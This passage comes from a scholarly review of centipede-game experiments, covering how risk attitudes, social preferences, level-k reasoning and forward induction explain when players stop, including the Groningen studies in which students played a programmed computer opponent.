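The students' lottery choices had no clear relation to whether they stopped at the first node. At the second node, each extra point of risk aversion was associated with a chance of stopping about two percentage points higher, significant only at the 10% level. The lottery choices were more clearly related to decisions in other tasks, so they did measure something. More risk-averse students were less likely to choose a tournament over a fixed rate per correct answer, and they offered more when another player could reject their division of a sum of money.

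In *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026) gave 297 people in Britain a 20-node centipede game and three tests of risk-taking. One test used lotteries with stated odds. In another, people learned the odds by sampling from two options. In the third, they pumped up a balloon for a growing reward, which they lost if the balloon burst.

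Overall, only the balloon test predicted play. The 63 people who always continued had pumped more than the 22 who never did. Among the other 212, how long people continued was related to their results on a test of patience but not to how much they had pumped. All the tests together, including one of planning, explained only about 7.5% of the variation in play.

Crosetto and Mantovani found a clearer link. In Jena, 210 people played a 12-node game 12 times, each time with a new partner, and rated their own willingness to take risks on a ten-point scale. Games lasted about 0.12 nodes longer for each extra point in the more cautious player's rating. This effect is small compared with that of making the payoffs harder to read, which lengthened games by about two thirds of a node, as much as five or six points on the risk scale would. Because players rated themselves after the games, their answers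 may partly reflect how they had just played.

*How Attachment Affects Economic Decision-making* (Lu, 2023), an undergraduate thesis with 126 participants in Shanghai, also reports that risk preference predicts play in a centipede game. Lu measured risk preference with a paid "bomb task". In the standard version, people collect boxes one at a time. Each box adds to their reward, but they lose everything if one of them contains a bomb.

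The balloon and bomb tasks resemble a centipede game in that a prize grows step by step and the player has to decide when to stop. The two tasks may therefore predict play because they measure how long people tend to keep going, rather than a general attitude to risk. The evidence from ordinary lotteries, which don't share this structure, is weak.

### Average risk aversion in a simpler game

Risk attitudes do better at explaining how groups behave. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, added risk aversion to a quantal response model. Such models work like Rosenthal's calculation about small doubts. Players usually choose the better option, but not always, and they allow for each other's errors.

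In one of Goeree and colleagues' games, each player chose between a safe option, which paid 160 or 200 cents depending on the other player's choice, and a risky option, which paid 10 or 370. The first player received the higher amount for some pairs of choices, and the second player received it for the others. In equilibrium, a risk-neutral second player would take the risky option 53% of the time. Goeree and colleagues proved that no amount of random error could bring this below 50% if both players were risk-neutral.

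In the experiment, 68 people played the game, and those in the second role took the risky option only 35% of the time. The model could account for this with an *r* of 0.44. Data from two earlier sets of experiments gave estimates of 0.42 and 0.43. Lottery choices by participants in the new experiments gave an *r* of about 0.31, so moderate risk aversion appeared both with and without an opponent.

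These estimates describe groups, so they don't show that the people who were cautious with lotteries were also cautious in the game. The estimate of 0.42 also raises a doubt about what *r* measures, because it comes from experiments in which Jack Ochs paid people in tickets for a prize draw. In theory, this should make everyone act as if they were risk-neutral. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the method failed, but their *r* may reflect something other than attitude to risk.

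Taken at face value, both estimates, 0.31 and 0.44, are below C's threshold of 0.48 in Game 1, so an average C who thought *g* and *h* equally likely would play *f*, though by a small margin at 0.44. Individuals varied more. Of the 78 people whom Goeree and colleagues could classify by their lottery choices, 39 had an *r* below 0.36, 26 were between 0.36 and 0.64, and 13 were above 0.64. If C is like a random member of this group and is evenly unsure about P's last move, the chance of *f* is between 50% and 83%.

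P's own attitude matters less. As *r* goes from 0.31 to 0.44, *p*\* rises only from 0.38 to 0.40, and at *r* = 0.93 it is still just under one half. Only five of the 78 people were more risk-averse than that, so nearly anyone in the group who thought *f* was as likely as *e* should have continued. Ghosh and colleagues meant even odds to give little guidance, but with this utility function they guide P more than C. If P stops in Game 1, the more likely reason is that P expects *e*, unless P is unusually risk-averse.

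### Stag hunts and the 11–20 game

In a stag hunt, two players choose at the same time between a safe option and one that pays more only if both choose it. *Behavioral Determinants of Play in a Stag-Hunt Coordination Game* (Kos, 2012) used a version at the University of Michigan in which the safe option always paid $3. The other option paid $4 if both players chose it and $1 if only one did. Like P in Game 1, each player chooses between a sure payoff and a gamble on what the other player will do.

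Kos measured risk attitudes with a list of lottery choices, a general question and a questionnaire covering six areas of life. None of these measures explained what people chose in the first round. The study was only a pilot, but earlier results are also mixed. Kos cites an experiment by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels in which people who took more risks with lotteries chose the cooperative option more often. Neumann and Vogt found no such link in a different coordination game.

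A weak link isn't surprising. A risk-neutral player in Kos's game needs to be two-thirds sure of the other player before giving up the $3. In the first round, players have nothing to base that judgment on, so one may guess 40% and another 90%. Differences that large can easily outweigh differences in risk aversion.

Attitudes to risk can also make people seem to reason less deeply than they do. In the 11–20 game, each of two players asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, you should ask for 19. If you expect them to have thought of that, you should ask for 18, and so on. Researchers use the number of steps to measure how deeply someone reasons, but each step also lowers the player's guaranteed payment by one.

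Li and Rong (2018), in *Choices in the 11–20 Game*, calculated that risk-neutral players in equilibrium would ask for 18 or more 30% of the time. With risk aversion of *r* = 1.37, the figure rises to about 47%. In their experiment with 96 people it was 68%, so accounting for risk aversion brings the prediction closer to the result but still leaves it too low. The most risk-averse people were significantly more likely to look like shallow reasoners.

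The same people didn't look like shallow reasoners in a beauty contest, where players try to guess the number closest to a set fraction of the average guess. The two measures of depth were unrelated. Reasoning further in the beauty contest doesn't mean giving up a sure payoff, so caution has less effect on what players choose. Centipede games are more like the 11–20 game in this respect. A P who takes the 2 marbles may have thought carefully about C and still prefer not to gamble.

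### Different tests give different answers

All this assumes that people carry the same attitude to risk from one situation to another, which is doubtful. *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) reviews studies in which the same people took several tests. Deck and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between two tests that used tables of lotteries, and the balloon test didn't correlate significantly with either. Harbaugh and colleagues found that nearly half of their participants switched between seeking and avoiding risk when the researchers changed how they asked the question.

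Crosetto and Filippin suspect that taking several tests is part of the problem, because people may play safe in one to make up for a gamble in another. They therefore gave each person only one of the five tests. The groups came from the same population, but their estimated risk aversion still varied greatly from test to test. Keupp and colleagues used a game in which people could help a partner who might later return the favour. People who took more risks in the balloon test gave more of this strategic help, while those who took more risks in the sampling test gave less.

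One possible reason is that some tests make people think in terms of losses. Many people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and Crosetto and Filippin suggest that a test can trigger this by giving people an amount to compare bad outcomes with. In Game 1, P might see the 2 marbles as already won. Continuing then offers a gain of 2 or a loss of 1. If losses count double, P should continue only if *f* has a better than even chance. A P with an *r* of 1 has the same threshold, but the loss-averse P might show no risk aversion in a test that didn't suggest a loss.

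The weak results in centipede games count somewhat less against risk attitudes because the tests of those attitudes agree poorly with each other. Suppose that Deck and colleagues' two lottery tests measured the same underlying attitude equally well, each with its own random error. Since the correlation between the tests was 0.21, each test's correlation with the true attitude would be the square root of that, or about 0.46. Even if the attitude completely determined how people played, neither test could have a higher correlation with play than this, so a small effect would be easy to miss.

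But if people have no stable attitude to risk across settings, better tests won't help. We could still choose an *r* to fit each person's play, but it would only describe that play. To explain the play, the same *r* would have to predict what the person does in another game.

These tests also measure only a player's own attitude to risk. In Game 1, P's belief about C's attitude may matter more, because it can change P's forecast from *e* to *f*, while P's own attitude moves *p*\* only slightly for most people. Lottery choices can't reveal that belief, so experimenters have to ask P about it, as Ghosh and colleagues did in Groningen.

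## The case for other motives and limited reasoning

So far, we have assumed that C and P each want only marbles for themselves. That makes *b* hard to justify in Game 1, because C gains from it only if P later plays *h* and gives up a marble. But P may be happy to give up a marble so that C gets more. Suppose P values each marble C gets as much as *w* marbles of P's own. Then *h* is worth 3 + 6*w* to P and *g* is worth 4 + *w*, so P prefers *h* if *w* is above 0.2. If *w* is above 0.2 for enough people, C has a good reason to play *b*.

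C may also have played *b* without thinking as far ahead as P's last move. Social preferences and limited reasoning can each explain why people continue, without assuming forward induction or any particular attitude to risk. Most of the evidence comes from longer games in which the pot keeps growing.

### A few altruists

In the first centipede experiments, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, report, people played ten rounds in the same role, with a new partner each time. There was a four-node game and a six-node game. These are the payoffs in the longer one:

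| The game ends at | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node 1 (Player 1 stops) | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Node 2 (Player 2 stops) | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Node 3 (Player 1 stops) | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Node 4 (Player 2 stops) | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Node 5 (Player 1 stops) | $6.40 | $1.60 |
| Node 6 (Player 2 stops) | $3.20 | $12.80 |
| The end (nobody stops) | $25.60 | $6.40 |

*Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) reports that only 37 of 662 games ended at the first node, and 23 went all the way to the end. Immediate stops were rarer in the longer game (0.7%) than in the shorter one (7%). *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2010) examines only the first round, before players had any experience, and finds that no game ended at the first node. The most common ending was node 3 in the four-node game (37.9%)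 and node 5 in the six-node game (34.5%).

McKelvey and Palfrey explained this by supposing that a few players are altruists who always continue. Selfish players can then profit from continuing too. At every node but the last, a player who continues ends up with half the sure payoff if the other player stops next, and can get four times as much if the other player also continues. A risk-neutral player should therefore continue if the chance of the other player continuing is above

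(1 − ½) / (4 − ½) = 1/7.

Suppose that 5% of players are altruists, that everyone knows this, and that nobody makes mistakes. In equilibrium, all selfish players continue at the first three nodes, and about 32% of selfish players continue at node 4. Counting the altruists, who all continue, 35% of players continue at node 4, and one in seven of those is an altruist. That proportion is just enough to make a selfish Player 1 indifferent between stopping and continuing at node 5, where about 10% of selfish players continue. Only altruists continue at node 6. The overall chance of stopping is zero at the first three nodes, 65% at node 4, and 86% at nodes 5 and 6.

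One altruist in twenty is enough to keep everyone in the game until node 4. Real players also stopped earlier than that, and McKelvey and Palfrey allowed for errors in both choices and beliefs. They estimated that players believed about 5% of players were altruists. These altruists needn't be selfless, because anyone who values a dollar for the other player at more than about 29 cents of their own would always continue in this game.

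Players in the model can learn from earlier moves. When Player 2 continues at node 4, the chance that Player 2 is an altruist rises from 5% to 14%. Players who use forward induction also treat a move as evidence, but of what a selfish player is planning.

### Caring about the other player's payoff

If altruism keeps games going, they should end sooner when continuing doesn't make the pot bigger. Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this with a pot that stayed at $3.20 and was split evenly at the first node, then more and more unequally. Kawagoe and Takizawa report that in the first round of the six-node game, 27.6% of games ended at the first node and 55.2% at the second. Games ended much sooner than when the pot grows, but nearly three quarters of first players still continued, although neither altruism nor a wish for equal shares gave them a reason to.

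In a systematic review of the centipede experiments, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) concluded that concern for other people's payoffs is the most powerful explanation of why players continue. They count players who ask what would be best for the pair as showing this concern. But they also found that the risk of continuing and the size of the joint gain were among the strongest influences on play. A person who cares about a partner may still hesitate when continuing is risky, so their conclusion doesn't rule out an effect of risk attitudes.

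Psychologists call a person's preferences about how to divide payoffs a social value orientation. Cooperative people want the largest total, individualistic people want the most for themselves, and competitive people want to beat the other player by as much as possible. In *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016) worded the instructions to encourage one of these orientations. People played 20 rounds for real money with changing, anonymous partners. Those given cooperative or individualistic instructions continued longer than those given competitive ones.

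Other participants got neutral instructions, as in an ordinary experiment, and played much like the competitive group. They stopped sooner than people whose instructions encouraged them to think only of themselves, which is some evidence against the idea that ordinary players continue out of kindness. However, a cooperative orientation, measured with a questionnaire, did predict longer games.

In two later experiments, however, Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2017, *Reasons for cooperating in repeated interactions*) found that a wish to maximise the joint payoff could explain why people continued, but a wish to beat the other player couldn't. They did not find that players returned favours within a game, although fixed partners did cooperate more from one game to the next.

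In *Social Centipedes*, Le Coq, Tremewan and Wagner (2013) tried to strengthen social preferences directly. They divided 96 students in Konstanz into two groups by their taste in paintings, a method that usually makes people more generous to their own group. The students then played a six-node game with payoffs in the same proportions as McKelvey and Palfrey's. Students paired with someone from the other group tended to continue longer and earned 58 points on average, compared with 35 for those paired within their own group.

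Le Coq and colleagues think the students felt better able to predict people like themselves. In this game, a selfish, risk-neutral player should stop only if they are at least six-sevenths sure that the other player will stop next, and few people are that sure about a stranger. If this explanation is right, uncertainty can keep a game going even where an explanation based on kindness would predict an earlier stop.

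Social preferences can explain both early and late stopping, depending on which preference a player has. In Game 1, a P who cares only about equality takes the 2 marbles at *c*, because C then gets 1 and every later ending is less equal. A P who wants to beat C continues only if the chance of *f* is at least 60%, compared with one third for a P who cares only about their own marbles. A fair test has to measure social preferences in advance, as with risk attitudes.

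### Thinking a few steps ahead

In a level-*k* model, players are selfish but reason only a few steps. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on.

In the six-node game above, a level-1 Player 1 thinks that Player 2 is equally likely to choose any of four plans: stopping at node 2, 4 or 6, or never stopping. Against such an opponent, stopping at node 1 earns $0.40, planning to stop at node 3 earns $1.25 on average, node 5 earns $3.45, and never stopping earns $7.45. So a level-1 Player 1 never stops. A level-1 Player 2, reasoning in the same way, stops at node 6, so a level-2 Player 1 stops at node 5. If we continue this process, Player 1 has to reach level 6 to stop immediately. Most studies place people at levels 1 to 3, which would explain why so few stop at the first node.

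Kawagoe and Takizawa applied the level-*k* model to first-round choices from earlier experiments and their own, and compared it with a quantal response model, which allows for occasional mistakes. The level-*k* model fitted better overall, even when the quantal response model also included altruists. Iriberri and colleagues report that it fitted better in games with a growing pot, and that the two models did equally well when the pot was constant.

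### Sixteen different games

The usual games don't separate the theories well, which weakens these comparisons. In the standard six-node game, altruists, optimists and level-1 players in the first role would all continue to the end. When the pot is constant, most theories predict that players stop early.

Iriberri and colleagues therefore designed 16 six-node games in which the theories' predictions differ as often as possible. In eight of the games the pot grew, in two it stayed the same, in two it shrank, and in four it combined these patterns. In Bilbao, 151 people chose in advance where they would stop in each game and learned nothing about other people's choices until the end.

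The payoffs had a large effect on when players planned to stop. In the standard game, 4% of first players and 19% of second players planned to stop at their first opportunity, compared with 64% and 71% in one of the games with a shrinking pot. People who would have seemed unable to reason backwards in the standard game often chose the backward-induction move when waiting was less attractive.

Iriberri and colleagues then estimated what share of people each theory described best, judging by their choices across all 16 games. They did this once on the assumption that all mistakes were equally likely, and once on the assumption that costly mistakes were rarer:

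| Type of player | All mistakes equally likely | Costly mistakes rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | 31% | 43% |
| Level 2 | 21% | 8% |
| Level 3 | 11% | 6% |
| Quantal response | 27% | 29% |
| Backward induction | 8% | 11% |
| Optimist (assumes the best will happen) | 3% | 3% |

The model leaves out altruists and people who dislike inequality because they made up too small a share or fitted their type too poorly. When Iriberri and colleagues allowed milder forms of both preferences, about 14% of people fell into these groups, but they cared so little about the other player that they behaved almost exactly like selfish players who reason backwards from the end of the game.

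This is the strongest evidence against social preferences as a general explanation. However, the economist Paul Healy measured players' utilities and beliefs directly and found support for social preferences. Iriberri and colleagues reply that he used only games with a growing pot, where altruism has more influence.

The level-*k* result is also weaker than the shares suggest. If all mistakes are equally likely, the estimates imply that level-1 players chose at random 60% of the time. Since a random choice is sometimes the level-1 choice, they made that choice in about 55% of their games. This is well above the 25% expected from chance, but it leaves a lot of their behaviour unexplained.

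The comparison also provides little evidence about forward induction. Participants in Bilbao chose without seeing another player's move, so they had no unexpected moves to interpret. Extensive-form rationalizability also has players stop at their first opportunity in these games, so anyone who followed it would be classified as a backward-induction player. The candidate types didn't include any based on risk attitudes, so a cautious person had to be classified as another type.

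### Experience and skill

If people continue because they haven't thought the game through, practice should make them stop earlier. Nagel and Tang's students played a hundred rounds, but their stopping points drifted slightly earlier in only one of the five sessions and didn't move clearly towards the first of the twelve nodes in any of them. Over all rounds, first players chose to stop at node 7 or 9 about 59% of the time, and second players chose to stop at node 8 or 10 about 64% of the time.

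Students who had stopped first in one round tended to wait longer in the next, and those whose partner had stopped first tended to stop earlier. These opposite changes may be why play stayed near the middle.

Few of the students looked like altruists. A second player who never stops gives up money at the last node. Only 7.7% of second players' choices were to never stop, and two students made most of them.

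Experiments with chess players give mixed results on whether skilled players stop earlier. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that chess grandmasters always stopped at the first node, and that chess players stopped later when they faced students. Steven Levitt and colleagues repeated the experiment with other chess players. These players, including some who had reasoned backwards successfully in other games, played much like students.

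Skilled players may also judge an opponent's ability from earlier play. In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, Rampal (2020) found that experts in games with alternating moves took advantage of opponents who were poor at backward induction. They did so both when Rampal told them the opponent was inexperienced and when they had to infer it from the opponent's earlier play. Concern for the opponent's payoff did not influence their choices.

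Rampal's experts used past moves as evidence, as forward induction recommends, but inferred that their opponents were weak. He found that a model in which players look only a few moves ahead, and are unsure how far their opponents look, fitted better than level-*k* or quantal response. Iriberri and colleagues tried simpler players with limited foresight in their 16 games and found no support for them once the model included level-*k* players.

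### What players say while they choose

Models of this kind fit choices, but players can make the same choice for many reasons. In *Exploring cooperation and competition in the Centipede game through verbal protocol analysis*, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) asked players to think aloud. Six fixed pairs at the University of Leicester each played the standard six-node game ten times, with the partners in separate buildings. Only one of the 60 games ended at the first node, and 18 went to the end.

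Krockow and colleagues sorted the players' remarks into 32 motives. These are some of them:

| Motive | Mentions | Players (of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting the most for oneself | 33 | 10 |
| Getting the most for both | 24 | 7 |
| Equal payoffs | 19 | 5 |
| Testing what the other player will do | 15 | 5 |
| Beating the other player | 13 | 3 |
| Avoiding a loss | 8 | 3 |
| Getting the most for the other player | 7 | 3 |
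| Risk | 6 | 4 |
| Gambling | 5 | 4 |
| Trust | 2 | 2 |

Players rarely talked about risk or trust. Risk, gambling and avoiding a loss together came to 19 mentions out of roughly 300. But people can act cautiously without using the word "risk", and a player who stops to be sure of a good payoff may be counted as wanting the most for oneself, which was the most common reason for stopping.

Remarks about the other player's next move were more common. Eight players predicted where their partner would stop and planned around it at least once, and three also considered what their partner expected of them. Only one reasoned back to the beginning of the game. He saw that if he stopped at node 6, his partner would start stopping at node 5, and so on. So he let the game run to the end for eight rounds, taking £6.40 instead of £12.80, which an observer would probably have mistaken for altruism. He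 planned to stop at node 6 only when little time remained for his partner to retaliate.

There is no category for forward induction, but some players tried to explain a surprising move. One woman's partner kept continuing at the last node, which halved his own payoff. She reasoned that he must be seeing different payoffs on his screen, because otherwise his behaviour made no sense. This is close to the best-rationalization principle, since she looked for an explanation that made him rational, even if it meant doubting the instructions. Eight players also interpreted how long their partner took to decide.

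These counts come from 12 people in fixed pairs, so we can't use them to estimate how common each motive is in general. They do show that people with similar results can have very different reasons. The other pair who nearly always reached the end did so without any reasoning of this kind. One player wanted both to do well, and the other began out of curiosity.

### What this means for Games 1 and 2

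Level-*k* players rarely stop early in long games because doing so takes many steps of reasoning, but Game 1 is shorter. Suppose level-0 players choose at random at each node. A level-1 P continues, because an equal chance of 4 or 1 averages 2.5. A level-2 P also continues, because this P expects C to think *g* and *h* equally likely and therefore to play *f*. A level-3 P expects C to foresee *g* and stop at *e*, so P stops first.

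The answer is the same in Game 2, because a level-*k* player's view of the opponent is fixed in advance. Forward induction has an advantage here if people do treat the two games differently. Lin and Palfrey (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Extensive Form Games*, point out that a level-*k* player can see a move that contradicts this view and still learn nothing from it. In their version, players think that others may be at any lower level and revise this belief after each move.

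This revision can produce the same behavior as forward induction. In Game 1, no C above level 0 would play *b*, because even against a P who chooses at random, the best plan after *d* averages only 3.5 marbles, less than the 4 at *a*. If C does play *b*, P therefore concludes that C is choosing at random, and a risk-neutral P continues. In Game 2, a C who thinks ahead can sensibly play *b* and may well plan to stop at *e*, so P has more reason to stop. A P who continues only in Game 1 may therefore believe either that C is aiming for a higher payoff or that C is choosing at random.

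Supporters of forward induction can also reply that their inference holds under many social preferences. In Game 1, P gets 1 marble at both *a* and *e*, while C gets one more at *a* than at *e*. Playing *b* and then *e* is therefore still a bad plan for C, whether C is mildly generous or wants to beat P, and P can still expect *f*. The inference fails if C cares only about equality, because C then prefers both *c* and *e* to *a*.

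Georgalos (2019), in *Comparing Behavioural Models Using Data from Experimental Centipede Games*, argues that earlier comparisons were unfair because they assumed risk-neutral players who take probabilities at face value. Many people overweight small probabilities. By Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's estimate, they treat a 10% chance as if it were about 19%. That would lead an otherwise risk-neutral player to continue in McKelvey and Palfrey's game, where the threshold for continuing is about 14%.

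Georgalos added this overweighting, along with curved utility, to a quantal response model. The model explained the data better than level-*k* or altruism, and also predicted choices he hadn't used to fit it. It describes risk attitudes more broadly than a single *r* does, and under it even a risk-averse player could continue for a small chance of a large prize. But Georgalos inferred these attitudes from centipede choices, so his result doesn't show that the same people would treat lotteries the same way.

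## The Groningen experiments that set the two against each other

To test forward induction directly, experimenters need people who have just seen an opponent make a surprising move. Human opponents can't be relied on to make such moves, so Ghosh and colleagues programmed a computer to make them. Their first experiment, presented in 2015, seemed to support forward induction until they looked at individual students and the sizes of the payoffs. In 2017 they published a second experiment, with new payoffs and Harmen de Weerd as a co-author.

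### Six games in disguise

Each experiment had 50 students with little or no knowledge of game theory. After 14 practice games, they played 48 games for money, in eight rounds of six. Two of the six were Games 1 and 2. The others were:

- Game 1′, which starts at P's first node in Game 1, so that P chooses between *c* and *d* without having seen C move
- Games 3 and 4, which resemble Games 1 and 2 but give P 4 marbles at both *g* and *h*
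- Game 3′, which starts at P's first node in Game 3

The two kinds of induction recommend these first choices for P:

| Game | Backward induction | Forward induction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game 1 | stop | continue |
| Game 2 | stop | stop |
| Game 1′ | stop | stop |
| Game 3 | either | continue |
| Game 4 | either | either |
| Game 3′ | either | either |

A P who weighs only the gamble ahead should make the same choice in Game 1 and Game 1′, because the rest of the game is identical. But a P who reasons forwards should continue in Game 1 and stop in Game 1′. This comparison matters as much as the one between Games 1 and 2.

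People who play each other repeatedly may start to cooperate, which would hide how they reason about a single game. To avoid this, the experimenters had the students play against a computer and told them that it didn't learn from earlier games. They also redrew each game in every round, changing which trapdoors led left and right, to make it hard to recognise. In Games 1 to 4, the computer opened with *b* in six of the eight rounds and ended the game with *a* in the other two.

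The drawback is that people may reason differently about a machine than about a person. Ghosh and colleagues cite some reassuring evidence from a similar study by Hedden and Zhang. Everyone in that study played a computer, but the participants who were told they were playing a person made similar decisions to the rest.

### The first experiment

In Game 1 of the first experiment, C got 3 marbles for stopping at *a* and 2 for stopping at *e*. In Game 2 it was the other way round. In both games C could get 4 at *h*. The students earned €10 plus 4 cents for each marble they won.

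As a group, the students followed the forward-induction pattern, continuing more often in Game 1 than in Game 2 and more often in Game 3 than in Game 4. Of the 50 students, 42 continued at least as often in Game 1 as in Game 2, and 47 at least as often in Game 3 as in Game 4. These counts include students who continued equally often in both games of a pair.

The sizes of the payoffs could have produced the same pattern. Swapping C's payoffs at *a* and *e* changed what C had given up, but it also changed what C could get by stopping later. At the second node, C chose between a chance of 4 and a sure payoff, which was 2 in Game 1 and 3 in Game 2. The chance of 4 is more tempting next to a sure 2, so P had a reason to expect *f* in Game 1 and *e* in Game 2 without thinking about C's first move.

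Some students explained their choices this way. One wrote that the computer "took the option with the highest expected value". This student averaged 4 and 1 to get 2.5, which is more than 2 but less than 3. Another expected the computer to try for 4 marbles if it could otherwise have 2, but to take "the easiest way" if the difference was only one marble.

Payoff sizes can't explain a difference between Game 1 and Game 1′, which are the same from P's first node onward. Forward induction did badly in this comparison:

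| Games compared | Students who continued more often after seeing *b* | No difference | Students who continued more often without seeing *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1′ | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| 3 and 3′ | 12 | 21 | 17 |

These counts may exaggerate the reversal. Students had eight chances to continue in Game 1′ but only six in Game 1, because the computer ended the other two rounds. If the experimenters counted rounds instead of comparing proportions, a student who always continued in both games would be in the right-hand column. Even so, only two students continued much more often in Game 1, whereas a student who reasoned forwards would continue every time in Game 1 and never in Game 1′.

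If the reversal is real, *b* may have made the computer look unpredictable. In this version of Game 1, P got 2 marbles at *c*, 3 at *g* and none at *e*, so a risk-neutral P had to be two-thirds sure of *f* before continuing. A P confused by *b* could easily be less sure than that.

Only one student both chose in line with forward induction and explained those choices with similar reasoning. The student first assumed that the computer would maximise its marbles and expect the student to do the same, but noticed that it didn't always behave that way. After the break halfway through, the student took a risk whenever "the computer was not assuming that I would maximize my outcomes", and reported winning a lot more. This is close to the inference that P should make in Game 1, although the student seems to have reached it partly by watching what the computer did.

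Ghosh and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for forward induction in the experiment. They thought many students had instead considered how much risk the computer would take in the rest of the game.

### Types of player

Group averages can hide people who reason in different ways. In *How do adults reason about their opponent?*, Halder, Sharma and colleagues (2015) looked for types of player in the data from the first experiment. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of choices. They applied it separately to the first three and last three rounds in which students got to respond to *b*.

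In each half, one group roughly followed the forward-induction pattern and the other chose more randomly. Halder and colleagues used this to define three types:

- Expected players (24 students) followed the pattern in both halves.
- Learners (9) followed it only in the second half.
- Random players (17) followed it only in the first half (7 students) or not at all (10).

Thirty-one students followed the pattern in the first half and 33 in the second. Some changed a lot, but there is little sign that the group as a whole learned to play this way.

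The name "Expected" also somewhat overstates how well this group fits the pattern. According to *Studying strategies and types of players* (Ghosh and Verbrugge, 2018), these 24 students stopped more often than they continued in Game 1, where forward induction recommends continuing. They followed the pattern only in that they continued more often in Game 1 than in Game 2. Stopping guaranteed 2 marbles, while continuing could bring 3 or none, so many of them may have leaned towards *f* without being sure enough to continue.

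The rewards for playing well were small. Expected players earned €14.64 on average and Random players €14.42. The 22-cent difference is worth five or six marbles over 48 games.

Halder and colleagues also asked a final question about how the students thought the computer would move, and classified 48 students by the order of theory of mind in their answers. Five students didn't mention mental states, 27 described what the computer wanted or thought, and 16 described what it thought about them. Students who used higher orders took longer to make their first decision in a game.

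Theory of mind had little connection with player type. Halder and colleagues report that 69% of the second-order students were Expected players or Learners, and they regard this as support for their classification. But the share among all students was nearly the same, at 66%. In Ghosh and Verbrugge's later count, the share among second-order students was lower, at 9 of 16.

The eight Expected players who used second-order theory of mind seem the most likely to have reasoned by forward induction. Even so, four of them mentioned aversion to risk, either their own or the computer's, and three mentioned the computer's surprising choices.

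In some rounds, the experimenters also asked what students had expected the computer to do next. Of the 50 students, 37 gave at least one answer that didn't match their choice. Halder and colleagues count these answers as wrong, but some may have been sensible. A risk-neutral P who was 60% sure of *f* should have answered "*f*" and still stopped, because continuing in that version of Game 1 required P to be two-thirds sure.

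Ghosh and Verbrugge tried to identify students' reasoning from how long they took to decide. They simulated two simple strategies for Games 1′ and 3′. An "own-payoff" player looks only at their own marbles, while a "myopic" player compares only the current payoff with the next one. The simulated own-payoff players took about eight seconds, much like the real students, while the myopic players took about four.

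This suggests that many students didn't consider the computer's marbles when they moved first. But the comparison included only decisions that already fitted the own-payoff strategy, and neither simulation used forward induction or attributed a risk attitude to the computer. Top, Verbrugge and Ghosh (2018) later described a way to build such simulations automatically in *An automated method for building cognitive models for turn-based games*, which makes it easier to compare more strategies.

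### The second experiment

For the second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues chose payoffs that removed the main flaw of the first. Games 1 and 2 now had the payoffs described earlier, so they differed only in C's payoff at *a*. Games 3 and 4 differed in the same way. The experimenters also asked students to imagine a different computer opponent in every game.

In some rounds, half of the students had to predict the computer's next move before making their first choice, while the other half answered the same question after the game. Predicting the move first made no difference to how often students continued.

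As a group, students again followed the forward-induction pattern. They stopped at their first node more often in Game 2 than in Game 1 (*p* < 0.01), and more often in Game 4 than in Game 3 (*p* < 0.02). The simplest risk-based account, in which P weighs only the gamble ahead, does not predict these differences, because that gamble was the same in both games of each pair.

Most individuals, however, made little distinction between the games. Ghosh and colleagues counted the students whose number of stops differed by more than one round:

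| Games compared | More stops in the second game, as in the group pattern | Little difference | More stops in the first game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 31 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

If students who distinguished between Games 1 and 2 were equally likely to do so in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would occur about 6% of the time, and one as uneven as 10 to 0 about 0.2% of the time. The tendency is therefore probably real, but it comes from a minority of students. The 31 students who treated Games 1 and 2 alike could have been weighing gambles, reasoning backwards or following some simple habit, but they weren't consistently reasoning forwards.

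The choices in Game 1 also show this. Over the whole experiment, students got to respond to *b* in Game 1 on 300 occasions and reached the last node on 181 of them. If the computer behaved as the instructions described, it always played *f* after *b* in this game, so the students must have continued 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, they took 2 marbles when they could have had a certain 4, which no attitude to risk justifies. These students either hadn't worked out what the instructions implied or didn't believe it.

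At the last node of Game 1, students chose *h* in only 2 of 181 cases. As we saw earlier, a P who values each of C's marbles at more than a fifth of one of their own should choose *h*, so hardly anyone cared that much about the computer's marbles. In Games 3 and 4, students got the same number of marbles either way, but they still left the computer with 1 marble instead of 6 about 60% of the time. One student who let it have the 6 said the other choice "felt wrong", even against a computer.

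Backward induction described the students' choices no better. A player following either backward or forward induction would stop in Game 1′, but only 13 of the 50 students stopped in more than half of its rounds.

The new payoffs may be part of the reason. P's gamble was now between 4 marbles and 1, instead of 3 and none, while the sure payoff was still 2. A risk-neutral P therefore needed to be only one-third sure of *f* to continue, down from two-thirds. Ghosh and colleagues also suspect that raising C's payoff at *h* from 4 marbles to 6 led students to think the computer would try for it. Both changes make continuing more attractive to someone who weighs gambles, without affecting what forward or backward induction recommends.

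### The same games in Israel and India

Ghosh and colleagues later used the games from the second experiment to compare groups of 50 students in the Netherlands, Israel and India. Possible payments ranged from the price of a coffee to the price of a pizza. The Dutch group is probably the same as in 2017, since both had 26 men and 24 women and the same experimenter, Eric Jansen. If so, only the Israeli and Indian groups replicate the earlier experiment.

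The study reports differences between games as regression coefficients, which the table shows as odds ratios. The odds are the number of times students continued for each time they stopped. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds of continuing were half those in the comparison game.

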